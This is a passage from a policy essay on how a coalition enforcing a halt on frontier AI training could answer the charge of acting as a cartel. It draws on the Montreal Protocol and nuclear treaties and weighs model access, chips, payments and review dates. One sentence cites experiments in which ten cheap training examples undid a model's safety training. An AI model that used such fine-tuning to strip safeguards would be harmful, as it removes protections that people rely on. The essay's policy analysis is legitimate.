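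A shared danger is therefore a good reason to stop every country at some limit, but a weaker reason to stop one country far below a limit that another has already passed.

Supporters of a strict halt can answer that nobody knows where the danger begins, so every large training run adds some risk. The chips and skills that bring a follower up to the leader's level would also help it go further. Existing models can do harm too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and more owners would mean more chances of misuse. These are serious reasons, but they justify the gap only to the extent that closing it would add danger. Letting a follower rent the leader's model in a monitored data centre would add fairly little. If the coalition refused even that, safety would hardly explain the refusal, and the cartel charge would be difficult to rebut.

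The answer does change for a government that doubts the risk: the more it doubts the danger, the smaller the remaining gap has to be before it would willingly sign. Suppose a government values everything it could lose in an AI catastrophe at 1,000, and its loss from staying behind at 30. The halt is worth joining if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 3 percentage points. The government will accept the gap if it expects a reduction of 10 points, but if it expects a reduction of only 1 point, it will refuse unless other terms bring the loss from staying behind below 10.

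The calculation leaves out the temptation to stay outside an agreement while others halt, which would give a state most of the safety without halting itself. Better terms can't remove that temptation entirely, which is why the MIRI agreement also has export controls.

If the danger is real, a government that doubts it still has no right to expose everyone else to it. But the leading states gain when others believe in the danger, so other governments have good reason not to take their word for it. Those governments would need evidence that scientists from outside the leading states could examine and test. Even if the coalition was right to restrain a government that doubted the danger, that government could fairly ask for compensation, since it would believe it was giving up a great deal for nothing.

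### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave latecomers lighter duties in dealing with a shared danger. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, were destroying the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. Industrial countries, which had used most of the CFCs, had to cut their use to half the 1986 level by the end of the century. Article 5 let a developing country postpone each step by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year.

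The delay wasn't enough for China and India, which stayed out at first and asked for money and technology. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, or by 2010 in developing countries, and set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrial countries later moved their own deadline up to 1996, while developing countries kept theirs.

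Developing countries also share control of the fund, with seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that runs it. Rich countries had paid in more than $4 billion by 2020, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol by September 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified it.

Unequal duties were probably not the only reason for this success. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with states that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. But China and India had asked for something like the fund and joined soon after it was created, so it very likely influenced their decisions.

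The Montreal Protocol faced a similar cartel charge. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* that European companies suspected their American competitors of supporting controls because they had secretly developed substitutes to sell. Developing countries worried about having to buy those substitutes from the companies that held the patents. The protocol's fund could pay for licences, which addressed the developing countries' worry in practice even if the suspicion about the American companies' motives was true.

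The allowance for developing countries was very generous on paper. China and India together had about 2 billion people in 1990, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986. But from 1995 to 1997 China used about 58,000 tonnes a year and India less than 7,000. Few countries want to build an industry around a product that will soon be illegal, especially if somebody will pay them to adopt the alternative.

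CFCs were much easier to replace than advanced AI would be. People used them to refrigerate food and to clean circuit boards, and within a few years other chemicals or methods could do these jobs at a modest cost. A new refrigerator without CFCs cools as well as an old one. No army depended on having more CFCs than its rival. A state that gives up training a stronger AI model has no such substitute, because the halt would also forbid anything that could do the same work.

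The damage from CFCs also accumulates tonne by tonne. Ten more years of modest use in poor countries delayed the recovery of the ozone layer but didn't prevent it. The treaty even survived some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was emitting CFC-11, whose production should have ended, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. But if a single training run could produce a dangerous superintelligence, an AI treaty might fail because of one late deadline or one undetected violation.

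The Montreal Protocol is therefore a good model for payments and shared control, but a poor one for a later deadline on the dangerous activity itself.

### Access to models and chips

The leaders could promise every party access to their best existing models and the computing power to run them, on the same terms their own companies get. A follower would then have much of the practical benefit of a stronger model without training one.

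Some proposals contain parts of this. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggests an international agency that would monitor AI development and promote access and benefit-sharing. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, discusses monitored cloud computing with subsidised access for countries that can't afford their own. He argues that restrictions without such an alternative would drive users to smuggled chips and unmonitored services. That gives the coalition its own reason to offer access, since it can inspect a data centre it helps to run.

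The need is large. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers some evidence that guaranteed access to a technology's peaceful uses persuades states to sign. The treaty bans nuclear weapons for every member, so it gives none of them special privileges. Its preamble nevertheless guarantees the right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Futter and Samuel (2023) argue in *Accommodating Nutopia* that many developing countries would not have signed without that guarantee, and that the treaty would have struggled to find the fifty states it needed to come into force. On their account, equal rules alone would not have satisfied these countries,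 which wanted electricity as well as disarmament.

Article IV of the NPT also promises peaceful technology, but leaves much to the exporters' discretion. According to Tannenwald, many non-nuclear states feel that the nuclear powers have since reinterpreted the promise by pressing others to give up enriching uranium while continuing to enrich it themselves. An AI treaty would need to specify which models and how much computing it promises, and at what price. Müller notes that exporters and developing countries disagree about whether need or the market should determine access. A promise of access "on equal terms" would not settle this, because a market price is the same for everyone but still too high for many.

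The main objection is that the safest form of access is the least dependable. If a follower uses the model through an American company's servers, Washington can cut it off in a quarrel, but if the follower gets a copy of the weights, nobody can take the copy back. Gomes cites experiments in which ten training examples, costing under 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. A copy in a sealed data centre on the follower's territory, which neither side could open or switch off alone, might be a reasonable compromise, but it would need tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't yet work well enough.

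### Retirement or catch-up training

The gap would also narrow if every state had to switch off its models above the training cap, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention required states to destroy their stocks. The MIRI agreement does not require this.

Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection to equality holds that taking something from the better off is no improvement if it benefits nobody. The objection is strong against retiring a model that doctors and engineers use every day, since followers would lose access to it too. It is weaker between military rivals, because a state can become safer when its rival becomes weaker. Retirement therefore makes most sense for systems that threaten other states, but these are also the systems their owners would be most tempted to copy and hide.

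A coalition could instead let the followers catch up by giving them a higher training ceiling or a later deadline. The MIRI agreement makes exceptions for particular uses but not for followers. One objection is that a catch-up allowance would add the training that the halt is meant to stop. A supporter could reply that another model at an existing level of capability is less dangerous than the first model at a new level. This is partly right, but if the allowance were set in FLOP, it would eventually permit models above the existing level.

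In the earlier example, state A's best model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a follower allowed the same amount two years later could train a model that would have taken A nine times as much. To hold followers to A's old level, the ceiling would have to fall to about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations by then. State B, with 10,000 chips, could complete a run of that size in a little over five months. State C, with 2,000, would need more than two years, and the ceiling would fall well below the size of its run before it finished. So the allowance would mainly help the follower that was already closest to A.

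The coalition would also have to decide which countries count as followers. The Montreal Protocol based this on consumption per person. The United States has about 22 times as much high-end AI computing capacity per person as China, based on Federal Reserve estimates, so a similar rule could easily class China as a developing country. Washington would be very unlikely to accept a higher ceiling for its main rival.

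One supervised run shared by all the followers would add less danger than a separate run in each country. Belfield proposes a joint project of roughly this kind, though he would have the United States and its allies lead it. A project meant to answer the cartel charge would have to put the followers in charge of the model, with the leaders as inspectors.

### Payments and end dates

Payments could cover chips, electricity, training for engineers or work to adapt models to local languages. In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund for countries that lack computing power, data and skilled staff, though it did not connect the fund to a halt. The sums needn't be enormous. At 2025 prices, raising state C from 2,000 chips to 10,000 would cost about $250 million, close to the Multilateral Fund's first budget.

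The money could come from a levy on the extra profit the halt creates. Suppose a company earns $30 billion a year from a model that would have earned $10 billion once competitors caught up. By stopping the competitors, the halt is worth $20 billion a year to that company. This is the profit of an economic cartel, and a levy on it would give the leaders less reason to want a halt for commercial advantage. Nobody could measure the amount exactly, because it depends on what competitors would have done. But even a rough levy would answer the complaint about motive better than a statement of good intentions.

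Deciding what the followers have lost is harder. The Multilateral Fund could compare the cost of a factory that used CFCs with the cost of one that didn't, but nobody can reliably price the discoveries a country might have made with a model it never trained. Money also does little to reassure a state that fears military inferiority.

An end date would make the gap temporary, as Tannenwald's argument requires. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, could last for decades.

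Setting a fixed end date for the halt has a serious drawback. The danger might be just as great when that date arrived, and laboratories would spend the last year preparing to race. A fixed date also might not help the followers. If A still had fifty times as many chips as C, it could do fifty times as much training in the first month after the halt.

A review date is safer, but the NPT shows how little one review can achieve. In 1995 Arab governments let the treaty be extended without a vote in exchange for a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East, including Israel, to join. In doing so, they gave up their best chance to demand more. A conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons was promised for 2012 but did not take place that year, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in 2013. Its ambassador, Hisham Badr, said that countries in the region felt they had been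 "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

Putting the ban on dangerous training and the promises of access, chips and money on separate schedules would avoid part of this problem. The ban could continue until the evidence changed, while the promises would have fixed deadlines and come up for renewal every few years. If the leading states missed a deadline, they could lose their votes on the council until they caught up.

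A schedule for narrowing the gap would make a considerable difference even if it never closed it. Nye cites the physicist Richard Garwin's calculation that if the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls each year to 80 per cent of the year before, the total risk for all time is about 5 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a disadvantage. If the gap shrinks by a fifth each year, a follower's total disadvantage over all time equals five years at the starting level, whereas a gap that stays the same for thirty years produces six times that total.

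### What three kinds of state would want

A near-rival such as China, a middle power with its own AI laboratory such as Britain or South Korea, and a state with none would rank these terms differently.

| Term | Near-rival | Middle power with a laboratory | State with no laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting the leaders' models | Useful, but unsafe to rely on | Useful, and also a competitor to its own models | Very useful if cheap |
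| Copies of the weights | Wants them | Wants them, to build on | Of use only with chips and engineers |
| More chips | High priority | High priority | Useful with money and electricity |
| Retirement of the largest models | Attractive if the leader loses more | Attractive to its companies | Harmful if it rents those models |
| Higher training ceiling | High priority | Useful if it has enough chips | Almost worthless |
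| Payments | Low priority | Moderate | High priority |
| Dated reviews | Wants them if its chip industry is improving | Wants them, with a vote | Wants them, with a vote |

The near-rival cares most about its position relative to the leader. It would want chips, chipmaking equipment and permission to reach the leader's level, and it couldn't safely depend on a service that the leader might switch off during a crisis. As a founder of the coalition, it would have the bargaining power to ask for these concessions, though they are the ones the leader would least like to make.

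A middle power may compare itself with its peers more than with the United States. Tannenwald describes how South Korea, a close American ally, sought permission in 2013 to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. South Korean leaders found it deeply unfair that Washington allowed Japan and European countries to do so. A private bargain that gave one ally better access to models or chips could therefore offend several others. Published terms for the whole group would be safer, even if each country got a little less.

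States with no laboratory are the largest group, and their requests are the easiest to meet. Subsidised access, some money and a vote would give them more than they could expect from an unrestricted race. They would have good reason to resist the retirement of existing models, even if it would please the near-rival, because they would lose models they used and get nothing in return.

A coalition could thus win over most governments with modest concessions and still fail to satisfy the few that could break the halt, as supporters of the nuclear test ban failed to satisfy India.
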